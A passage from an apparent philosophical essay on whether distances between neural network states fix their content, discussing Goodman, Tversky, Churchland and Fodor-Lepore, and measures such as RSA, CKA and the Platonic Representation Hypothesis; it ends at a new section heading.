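Counting only basic predicates, and leaving out contrived ones such as "is either 'Paris' or 'banana'", does not settle which words are similar, because which predicates are basic depends on the language. Suppose our basic predicates are "names a capital" and "names a place in France". "Paris" and "Lyon" agree on one of the two, and "Paris" and "banana" agree on neither. Someone else starts with "names a capital" and "blunt", a new predicate that is true of a word if it names both a capital and a place in France, or neither. "Paris" and "banana" are both blunt, but "Lyon" is not. In this language, "Paris" agrees with "banana" on one basic predicate and with "Lyon" on none. Our language can define "blunt", and theirs can define "names a place in France"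 as true of a word when "names a capital" and "blunt" are both true of it or both false. The two languages draw the same distinctions but give different similarities, much as two sets of coordinates for one layer can support the same outputs with different neighbours.

The theorem shows that any ranking of likeness depends on a decision about which predicates matter, even if nobody made that decision on purpose. It does not show that similarity is an illusion, because it assumes that all sixteen predicates count equally, and nobody sorts words, birds or luggage that way.

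### How people judge likeness

People often judge similarity quickly and with fair agreement, but a distance may not describe their judgments. A mathematical distance has to satisfy three conditions: nothing is nearer to a thing than the thing itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) doubted that judged similarity meets any of the three. Against the detour condition, he gave the example that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is close by, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar at all. If Jamaica and Cuba are 1 unit apart, and Cuba and Russia are also 1 unit apart, then Jamaica and Russia can be at most 2 units apart, however different people judge them to be. The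 respect in which the countries are compared changes from geography to politics, and a single distance cannot represent that change.

Tversky's best-known evidence concerns direction. People preferred to say that North Korea is like China, not that China is like North Korea, and they rated the first similarity higher. He proposed a formula, the contrast model, in which A and B are the sets of features that a person attends to in the objects a and b:

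S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features both a and b have, A − B those only a has, and B − A those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are the weights on the three sets, in that order. Suppose every feature adds 1 to f, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. A person thinks of two features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and four that only China has. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, and that of China to North Korea is 2 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −1.4. The scores differ because unshared features count more when they belong to the country named first, and China has more of them.

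These asymmetries are small and not always easy to find. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) had students rate the similarity of 17 pairs of things on a 20-point scale. Reversing the order changed the average rating by about one point, and students rated China as more similar to Korea (12.2) than Korea to China (11.4), the opposite direction from Tversky's result. The asymmetry also doesn't make resemblance an adequate account of representation. North Korea and China are each somewhat like the other, whereas the Duke of Wellington does not represent his portrait at all.

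Tversky also tested whether the other options available affect which things seem alike. As Medin and colleagues describe the study, some participants sorted countries into groups, and others chose the country most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky proposed that people give more weight to features that divide the set into groups. With Poland in the set, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced it, the natural division was geographical, which put Austria with Hungary.

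Part of this shift may have a simpler explanation. Norway resembles Sweden, so it can take votes from Sweden without changing anyone's view of Austria, and Poland can do the same to Hungary. The percentages imply that Poland got 15% in the first set and Norway 26% in the second, so the total Scandinavian share falls only from 49% to 40%. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens had mixed results. It found an average effect of 4.75%, but no significant effect of the kind Tversky proposed (0.41%) in what remained. The choice set therefore changes people's answers, but whether it changes the weights they give to features is less certain.

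The contrast model also doesn't explain how people choose the relevant features, which is the difficult step. Tversky writes that people first extract a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and then compare the lists. The formula describes only how features combine once a person has selected and weighted them.

### What comparison adds

Medin and colleagues accepted that things are similar only in particular respects, but denied that someone has to state those respects beforehand. They argued that comparing two things helps determine which respects people use.

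In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump on the side counted. Each student saw it beside a drawing with exactly three prongs or beside one with exactly four. Students mostly described the ambiguous drawings in ways that matched the companion, with an average of 15.75 matching descriptions per drawing and 4.86 that fitted the other reading. They thus gave the same drawing incompatible descriptions, "three prongs" in one comparison and "four prongs" in another. When the drawings were unambiguous, the pattern reversed, and students tended to mention what set the drawing apart from its companion.

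In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9, seeing either one pair at a time or two pairs together. They rated "sunrise" as more similar to "sunbeam" (5.2) than to "sunset" (4.6) when the pairs appeared separately, but as more similar to "sunset" (6.4) than to "sunbeam" (5.7) when the pairs appeared together. Medin and colleagues suggest that a pair of opposites shown alone draws attention to the one dimension on which they differ, while a third word draws attention to what the opposites share. Complete reversals like this occurred in only two of eight sets of opposites and two of thirty sets built around metaphors, but the average ratings moved in the same way.

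These results count against the view that each thing has a fixed list of features that people simply look up when they compare things. They also support a reply to Goodman. Medin and colleagues point out that a judgement of similarity usually combines many properties, so the word "similar" is not redundant, as it would be if people always meant one specific property by it. A list of respects also does not explain how people combine those properties. A general claim of likeness can also suggest further properties to check. If two snakes are alike in many respects, it is reasonable to worry that both are venomous, even though nobody has checked. Nearness between vectors can be useful evidence in the same way, because two states that match on most of what a network computes may well match on something a researcher has not yet measured.

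Unlike the drawings, two stored vectors from a trained network do not change when a researcher computes the cosine between them. The formula also treats every comparison alike, so any selection of respects must have happened earlier, in training or in the researcher's choice of layer, texts and measure.

### What one distance adds together

Euclidean distance and the dot product both add up one term for each entry of the vectors. Suppose the three entries of a small network's states track an object's size, colour and shape. An object at (0, 0, 0) is 3 units from one at (3, 0, 0), which differs only in size, from one at (0, 3, 0), which differs only in colour, and from one at (√3, √3, √3), which differs by a smaller amount in all three. The total alone does not show how much each entry contributed.

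The sum is weighted even though the formula shows no weights. If training makes the colour entry range from 0 to 30 and the size entry from 0 to 3, colour will dominate most comparisons. These ranges might arise because the task depends on colour, as sorting fruit by ripeness does. They might also be an accident of the training method, like the arbitrary scalings that can determine the cosines of a recommender system. In the same way, comparisons can come to depend on respects that nobody intended, such as how common a word is.

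Nearness also doesn't show whether a group of neighbours has anything in common. Goodman's example is three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is on all three. If we record the presence of red, blue and yellow with a 1, the discs become (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and each pair has a cosine of 0.5 and a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. Suppose three other discs are all half red, and their other halves are blue, yellow and green. With a fourth entry for green, they become (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Each pair has the same cosine and distance as before, although in this group a single colour, red, explains the likeness of every pair.

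The first three discs do have something in common, since each has two of the three colours, and their vectors all extend equally far along the direction (1, 1, 1). But the distances are the same in both groups, so they cannot determine whether "has two of the three colours" counts as a feature of the discs, on a par with "is partly red".

### Predicting features from embeddings

The discs show what is possible in principle, and researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether embeddings contain knowledge of particular properties. A common method, property inference, uses psychologists' lists of the features people give for everyday things, such as that a raven is a bird. Researchers fit a mapping from each word's embedding to its listed features and test it on new words. If the mapping predicts the features well, they usually conclude that the embeddings encode them.

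In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion with several controls. They fitted a linear mapping from BERT's word vectors, taken before context influences them, to three collections. The McRae collection lists 2,526 features for 541 nouns, and the Buchanan collection covers more than 4,000 words. In both, most words lack most features. The Binder collection instead rates about 530 words on dimensions such as taste and brightness, and the experiment used 62 of these dimensions. The researchers scored the mapping on the first two collections with F1, which combines the share of predicted features that are correct with the share of real features that the mapping found. For Binder, they used the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the dimensions. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

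| What the mapping had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| the real features, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| random numbers in every cell, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| random features, as many per word as in the original, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| differences in length between the word and the feature's name, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| the real features, from the real features themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

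Most studies compare their results only with random numbers, and by that comparison the embeddings seem to contain a lot of knowledge. The other controls make the scores harder to interpret. BERT cannot contain information about features that the experimenters assigned to words at random, yet the mapping predicted these features well above the baseline, so some of the score must come from the shape of the table and the method of fitting. On Binder, the number of letters by which a word differs from the name of a dimension was almost as predictable as the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the length differences are tied. In the last row, even a mapping that had the answers as its input scored only 0.27 on McRae, so a score of 0.25 could be due to information missing from BERT or to the limits of the method.

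Another control replaced each noun's categories in the McRae collection with random ones, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of what the mapping had to predict stayed the same. A noun in this collection has about 13 features on average, and few of them are categories (a raven has three).

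The most informative comparison used neighbours instead of features. For each word, Herasimchyk and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbours of the predicted vector and checked how many were also among the word's ten nearest neighbours in the original collection. On Binder, the overlap was 56% for the real ratings, 30% for the length differences and 19% for random features. The nonsense target that had earlier scored almost as well as the real one now scored much lower. The mapping therefore did carry real information about which words are similar to each other.

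Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such mappings recover similarity between concepts, not the properties that produced it. In a list of features, two rows are similar because they share features. Even if "raven" and "crow" are also close in the embedding space, the same features need not have brought them together there. A given cosine can arise from any number of features, and the two similarities may have a common cause. Ravens and crows are similar animals, so they share many properties and also turn up in similar sentences. A network could learn from the sentences that the words are alike without representing feathers, beaks or any other particular property.

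The experiment covers only one layer of one older model, two methods of prediction and three collections of features. Real features were more predictable than random ones, which suggests that the vectors carry something related to them. The result shows that neither a good overall score nor a matching pattern of neighbours can establish which properties a vector encodes, but it does not show that BERT lacks knowledge of properties. To identify the encoded properties, a researcher has to test them one at a time, controlling for everything that usually accompanies each one.

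### Innate and natural similarity

One reply to Goodman's argument is that not all respects are equal. His own puzzle about emeralds, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, presents this reply in its strongest form. A thing is "grue" if someone observed it before a certain time and found it green, or if nobody observed it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue. On the evidence alone, we have as much reason to expect the first emerald observed after that time to be grue, and so blue, as to expect it to be green. Yet nobody expects a blue one, apparently because green things really resemble each other and grue things do not.

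The philosopher W. V. Quine held that the resemblance comes from us. Quine (1969) says that the intuitive reason for expecting green is similarity, "however subjective", and that green emeralds form a kind. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he argues that some standard of similarity has to be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without what Quine calls a prior spacing of qualities, everything would be equally like everything else, and the animal could never form a habit. Watanabe's count supports the same conclusion, because a learner that gave all predicates equal weight would have no reason to generalise in one direction rather than another.

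Quine's spacing supplies the weights that Goodman asked for, at least for creatures built like us, but it does not yet supply content. If an animal treats red circles as more like pink ellipses than like blue triangles, we learn how it will respond, but not whether its internal state represents redness, roundness or the food that usually follows. Spacing can still contribute to content when something else provides a starting point. If a parent points to a ripe tomato and says "red", the pointing connects the word to something in the world, and the child's spacing helps determine which other things the word will cover. Goodman would also dispute that similarity explains our habits of prediction, since he holds that those habits set the standard of similarity.

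Quine did not regard the innate standard as final. In a line quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution quotes Quine on evolving similarity*, he writes that in a later, scientific sense things are similar insofar as they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". By this standard, two states of a network would be similar if one could replace the other without changing what the network does next. Two states could share a role in this way while lying far apart in representation space.

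David Lewis held that the world, not the observer, determines which respects of similarity are privileged. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* explains his distinction between abundant and sparse properties. There is an abundant property for every class of things. A raven and a writing desk share the property of being a raven or a writing desk, but this does not make them alike. Sharing sparse, or natural, properties does make things alike, and on this view "green" is far more natural than "grue", whatever anyone thinks. If Lewis is right, Watanabe's theorem describes what happens when we count properties that have no bearing on similarity.

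Natural properties would give the things in the world an objective ranking of likeness, but a network's distances need not match it. Embeddings are sensitive to how often words appear on the internet, which is one of the least natural respects in which two words can be alike. Lewis also held that natural properties help determine meaning. On his view, if a speaker's use of a word fits both "green" and "grue", the word means green because green is the more natural property. This bears on content, but use has to narrow the candidates before naturalness favours one property in the world over another, and neither step involves the distance between two internal states.

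### Weights from training

For neural networks, the most direct reply to Goodman is that training determines how much each respect counts, as it does in the small-weight networks of Theiss and colleagues. Training enlarges the differences that help with the network's task and shrinks others, so the network does not weight all sixteen predicates equally. Similarly, Medin and colleagues cite long-standing research in which animals and people learn to attend to the dimensions that matter and ignore the rest.

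The resulting rankings often agree with ours. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), Lake and Murphy concluded that language models were fairly good models of how similar people take words to be, but not of what people mean by words. In their view, a word has to connect to a concept that lets a speaker pick out dogs, describe a scene or follow an instruction, and the models of the time lacked many of these connections. Newer models do much more of this, but however capable a model is, agreeing with people about which words are alike is different from connecting those words to concepts.

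Training therefore makes distances in a network non-arbitrary. Suppose a network learns to sort parcels by weight, and training stretches one direction so much that nearby states almost always come from parcels of similar weight. Nearby states are now similar in a particular respect, which nobody had to choose by hand. But that respect is weight because of how the direction relates to parcels and to the task. If every heavy parcel in the training set was also large, the distances would be the same whether the direction represented weight or volume, just as they could not distinguish representing dogs from representing dogs-or-dim-horses.

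Even if the direction represents weight, distances along it determine only differences in weight. Suppose parcels of 2, 5 and 7 kilograms produce three states, with distances of 3, 2 and 5 between them. The states might represent those weights correctly, or they might represent 3, 6 and 8 kilograms, in which case the network overestimates every parcel by a kilogram. The distances and the ranking of which parcels are most alike are the same under both readings, so they can't settle whether the network represents the weights correctly.

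## Comparing content between networks by their distances

The distances between three parcel states fit 2, 5 and 7 kilograms as well as 3, 6 and 8. But a trained network has thousands of states, and the whole pattern of distances between them might further narrow down what each one represents. Perhaps a state represents red because it is close to the state for orange, further from the one for yellow and further still from the one for blue. On this view, two networks share a concept when each has a state in the same place in the same pattern of distances, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

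### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended an early form of this view in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). He treated the activity of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, and took closeness in that space to be closeness in meaning. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the idea is attractive because it would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, why they recognise a word faster after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

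Churchland's standard illustration was a space of faces. Each dimension stands for a property people use to compare faces, such as nose width, and each face is a point whose position shows how much of each property it has. Faces whose points are close should look alike. Churchland drew three dimensions for simplicity but thought people use at least twenty.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named the view "state-space semantics" and attacked it in their 1992 book *Holism*. They restated and extended the attack in their 1999 paper "All at Sea in Semantic Space".

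Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that the same position in two spaces means the same thing only if the axes do, and sameness of meaning is what Churchland's theory was supposed to explain. Suppose one person's space of faces has axes for nose width and chin length, and another's has axes for nose width and body weight. The point (0.9, 0.2) is a face with a wide nose and a short chin in the first space, and the wide-nosed face of a light person in the second. We could say that an axis gets its meaning from its position in some further space, but then the axes of that space would need a meaning too. Churchland could instead say that red things give the redness axis its meaning by causing activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why dogs could not give the concept of a dog its meaning in the same way, in which case position would not be needed to explain the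 concept's meaning.

They also object that people have different background beliefs about the same subject, which philosophers call collateral information. In Fodor and Lepore's example, you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Suppose that Nebraska and Texas are 4 units apart in my space. In yours they also differ by 3 units on an axis for closeness to Guadalajara, so they are √(4² + 3²) = 5 units apart. It is hard to believe that you acquired a new concept of Nebraska when you learned where a Mexican city is. We could allow small shifts, but nothing in the vectors determines how small they must be. If we allow none, the theory leads to holism, on which the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others, and perhaps no two people share a concept.

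### Laakso and Cottrell's test

Laakso and Cottrell agreed with Churchland that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but denied that we need to compare axes. They proposed that a point in one space represents the same thing as a point in another if and only if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. To test for this, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs, measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. The correlation is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the lists have no linear relation.

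The table shows two invented networks that respond to three colours.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Distances: red–yellow, red–green, yellow–green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, two units | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3, 4, 5 |
| Network B, four units | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (8, 8, 8, 8) | (9, 1, 9, 1) | 6, 8, 10 |

In network A, one unit responds only to yellow and the other only to green. In network B, every unit responds to all three colours, so no unit in either network has a counterpart in the other. But the distances between states in B are double those in A, so the states form triangles of the same shape and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Moving, rotating or reflecting either triangle would not change this, because the distances would stay the same, nor would enlarging it, because correlation does not depend on scale.

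Correlation also ignores any constant amount added to every distance. A triangle with sides of 4, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with network A's 3-4-5 triangle, even though only the 3-4-5 triangle has a right angle. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) describes a version of the test from 2000 in which Laakso and Cottrell compared only the order of the distances from shortest to longest. That version allows even larger differences in shape.

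Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks the samples in four encodings, which they compared to the senses of different species:

- twelve readings of the light from the sample, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- the same readings written in binary, which needs 96 inputs;
- the same readings again, each spread as a bump over five inputs;
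- the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input per digit.

The last encoding sounds useless, but the list was ordered by colour, so the number carried some information about the answer.

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks that shared an encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the three encodings based on light readings were above 0.8, and those with the networks trained on list numbers were somewhat lower. The high correlations across encodings are less surprising given that all the inputs except the list numbers were already alike. Distances between the plain readings and distances between the bumps had a correlation of nearly 1, and both had a correlation of about 0.6 with the binary version.

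In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using list numbers and a fuller set of 61 light readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations:

| Distances compared | Light readings | List numbers |
|---|---|---|
| hidden layer and its own input | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| hidden layers of different sizes | 0.93 | 0.93 |

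The hidden layers did more than copy their inputs, and their size made almost no difference. But the correlation between networks trained on light readings and those trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason. Even so, the result is awkward for the view that sharing a concept consists in having matching distances, because both groups had learned to apply the same five labels to the same samples.

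The shared labels may also explain much of the agreement elsewhere. A network that sorts five colours well will tend to put the reds close together and far from the blues. Any two networks that do this will have short distances between many of the same pairs, however else they differ.

### Churchland's use of the result

Laakso and Cottrell called their measure "a robust criterion of content similarity". In 1998 Churchland adopted it as "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, because it works on networks with different inputs, connections and numbers of units. He also revised his theory. As Shea quotes him, a point now gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the world. The causal condition makes the theory more plausible, but it means distances alone no longer settle content.

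Fodor and Lepore replied that the result concerns the wrong kind of space. Each axis of a network's activation space measures how active one unit is, whereas the axes in their objection stand for properties, such as width of nose. Matching activity between brains with different numbers of neurons helps explain how those brains can be in the same state, much as one might explain how a wooden piece and a plastic piece can both be pawns. Concluding that the matched states also have the same content requires a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore did not find in Churchland.

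They also imagine two people who place rocks at the same point on axes for hardness, colour and weight, but one of them has an additional axis for animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Their concepts of a rock hardly seem alike, although they match on every shared axis. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we can compare a small space with a matching part of a larger one. It is less effective against the correlation test, because someone who thinks rocks are lively would also put them closer to turtles, which changes the distances.

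Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if we could measure it. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. A theory of content has to give the conditions under which a thought is true, and a range of similar conditions is not enough. The same difficulty applies to comparing the colour networks, because a correlation of 0.93 between two of them doesn't determine which samples either network would be wrong to call red.

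The problem of collateral information also remained. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that a supporter of Churchland cannot use these simulations to solve it. According to Shea, one of Calvo Garzón's complaints is that two networks can arrange the same contents differently and so fail the test. The colour networks were also an easy case because they all learned from the same labelled samples, so none had the equivalent of an extra belief about Guadalajara.

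Shea defends the experiment but gives distances a smaller role. On his theory, the vehicle of content in such a network is a cluster of hidden states rather than the activity of a single unit. Distances determine which states belong to the same cluster, but the cluster's content comes from those properties of its samples that are relevant to the network's outputs. Adding a hidden unit therefore need not add a dimension of meaning, so Fodor and Lepore are wrong to rule out shared content between layers of different sizes. Shea accepts Calvo Garzón's point that clusters with the same content can lie in different arrangements. He treats a high score as sufficient but not necessary for shared content, and only for networks that give the same outputs to the same samples. Within that limit the test is good evidence, but the matching clusters get their shared content from the samples and outputs,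 which the experimenter already knew to be the same.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists now make the same kind of comparison routinely. They call it representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a name that comes from a 2008 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The method can compare a brain with a neural network because it never matches neurons to units. A researcher shows the same pictures to a person in a brain scanner and to a network, and records a pattern of activity for each picture. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, describes the two steps that follow. If aᵢ is the pattern that picture i produces in system A, and r stands for correlation, a common choice is:

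1. For each system, build a table of dissimilarities: D_A(i, j) = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ).
2. Compare the tables over all pairs of different pictures: RSA(A, B) = r(D_A, D_B).

If step 1 uses Euclidean distance, this is Laakso and Cottrell's test. The choice of measure matters here too. Correlation is the cosine similarity of two patterns after subtracting each pattern's average from its entries, so unlike Euclidean distance, it ignores a pattern's overall strength.

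Grujičić gives a case in which the choice of distance measure changed a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned a region of the human brain that responds to faces while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° to the left and right. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis when the measure was correlation, but fitted both hypotheses equally well when it was Euclidean distance.

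### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit in a layer, and let Y be the table for another layer, with the same inputs in the same order. First subtract each column's average from its entries. Linear CKA is then

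CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding the squares and taking the square root. The formula has a simple interpretation. XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs as the first layer encodes them, and YYᵀ does the same for the second layer. If we write each of these tables out as one long vector, linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It is 1 when the tables are proportional.

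Rotating a layer replaces X with XR, where RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The table of dot products becomes XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the score stays the same. Multiplying every vector by c multiplies the whole table by c², which does not change a cosine. But a general invertible matrix D gives XDDᵀXᵀ, which is usually not proportional to XXᵀ.

For example, suppose layer X represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Y is the same layer with the first entry of each vector tripled. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 4, and XᵀY has 12 and 4, with zeros elsewhere in all three. The score is (144 + 16) / (√32 × √1312), or about 0.78.

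| Change to one layer's vectors | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, 1 − correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate them all about the origin | same score | can change | same score |
| multiply them all by one positive number | same score | same score | same score |
| multiply each by its own positive number | can change | same score | can change |
| add the same vector to all of them | same score | can change | same score |
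| stretch one direction | can change | can change | can change |

A low score can therefore come from a transformation that doesn't change the network's function, such as the tripling in the example. A researcher could choose a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear change, but that measure would not depend on which states are near which, so it could not support a theory that derives content from nearness.

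### The mimic effect

High scores can mislead too. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, with networks that learned to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten categories, such as dogs, cats, ships and aeroplanes. They trained one network on ordinary pictures and the others on pictures with one pixel altered. The pixel's position depended on the category, so every dog picture had it in one spot and every ship picture had it in another.

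The ordinary network ignored the pixel and performed equally well with and without it. The other networks relied on it, classifying the altered pictures perfectly but doing little better than chance on ordinary ones. In one condition, the experimenters placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the pattern of distances between categories in the ordinary network. If that network had dogs close to cats, the dog pixel went close to the cat pixel. On altered pictures, the RSA score between the network trained in this condition and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. On pictures without the pixel, the score was low.

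Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. Two properties of the pictures, here the look of a dog and the position of a pixel, can have the same pattern of distances between categories, so a network that tracks one produces the same geometry as a network that tracks the other. The same could happen with shape and glossiness if objects of similar shape in a set of pictures also tend to be equally glossy.

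The effect also appeared in comparisons with brains. A network that relied only on a small patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did. In these experiments, the researchers had copied the distances they wanted the network to reproduce, which makes the result look contrived. In a further study they used only the ordinary hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for animate things closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while a network with randomly placed pixels matched them significantly less well. Since most collections of pictures have such a hierarchy, colour or texture could produce the same effect without anyone intending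 it. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, this makes confounds plausible in published comparisons but does not show that any particular comparison is affected by them.

Someone who thinks that content consists in relations among states could accept the high score as showing that the two networks share content. Perhaps both represent dogs and merely recognise them by different signs, as one birdwatcher goes by song and another by plumage. But this reply has difficulty explaining the networks with other pixel placements. They learned the same ten labels, also from one pixel per category, and were just as accurate on altered pictures. Their scores were much lower only because their pixels were in different places. If distances determined content, moving the pixels would have changed what the network represents, although its relation to dogs stayed the same. And if both networks do represent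 dogs, they share a content that their distances don't reflect.

The scores also depended on the choice of test pictures. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence a modulation effect and illustrate it with two simple systems, one that compares inputs by straight-line distance and one that compares them by angle. The two systems gave nearly the same geometry for a set of birds and bicycles, but not for a set of dogs and aeroplanes. A theory that derives shared content from matching distances would have to specify which inputs the distances must match on.

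### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues used measures of this kind to support a much larger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because all of them are approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of an underlying reality. Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and matching texts to language models, and found that the vision models' representations were more similar to those of the better language models.

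Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of this comparison raise the scores of large models even when nothing is shared. One is width, the number of units in a layer. If two layers of widths d₁ and d₂ have activations that are independent random numbers with variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances between their units over n inputs is d₁d₂/(n − 1). Each chance covariance is small, but wide layers have many of them. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in each layer, linear CKA is about 0.5 for two unrelated layers. This chance score should be lower for real activations, whose units vary together, but it still rises with width.

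The other feature is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 layer pairs that could match by chance, and deeper models have more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the images and texts, recompute the whole result, including the choice of the best layers, and repeat this many times. They find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is the highest possible, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

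They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between how much the two models agreed and how capable the language model was.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
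| shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever their width, so the correction hardly changes the score. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances, and found no agreement after the correction. The models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result.

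Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, since matching all distances would also match neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and they claim only to have found little evidence that overall geometry converges. But Laakso and Cottrell's criterion requires the distances themselves to match, so by that criterion an image model and a language model may share very little content. If we required only the same neighbours, they would share more, but then we would have to explain why content depends on the order of distances and not on their size.

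### Alignment without content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if the Platonic hypothesis were right and every large network had the same geometry, this would not determine what the networks represent. They object to inferring from similar encodings that models represent the structure of reality, not to engineers calling any useful internal encoding a representation. Measures of alignment compare one set of internal states with another, so they can show that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways. But if a state in one network could stand either for dogs or for dogs and dimly lit horses, so could a matching state in another network.

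Landau and Keren think a case for content would also require researchers to identify which parts of a network carry content, explain how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role in the network's processing. They suggest that work on the mechanisms inside networks could provide some of this. They also allow a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on similar statistics of their data, but this implies nothing about reality as such.

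Landau and Keren cite the Aristotelian result as a practical illustration of their argument, but the two problems are separate. Gröger and colleagues showed that some agreement between models is due to chance. Landau and Keren's argument applies just as much to perfect agreement that isn't due to chance.

Agreement between a vision model and a language model is still informative. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the words "a dog on a beach" have little in common except the scene. If both models place this item near the same others, their states probably carry information about scenes, not just about patches of colour or the spelling of words. The comparison might also expose a mistake, though the distances would not show which model was wrong. For example, a vision model might place the dimly lit horse among the dogs while a language model, given the caption "a horse at dusk", places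 it among the horses.

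## From a pattern of distances to things in the world

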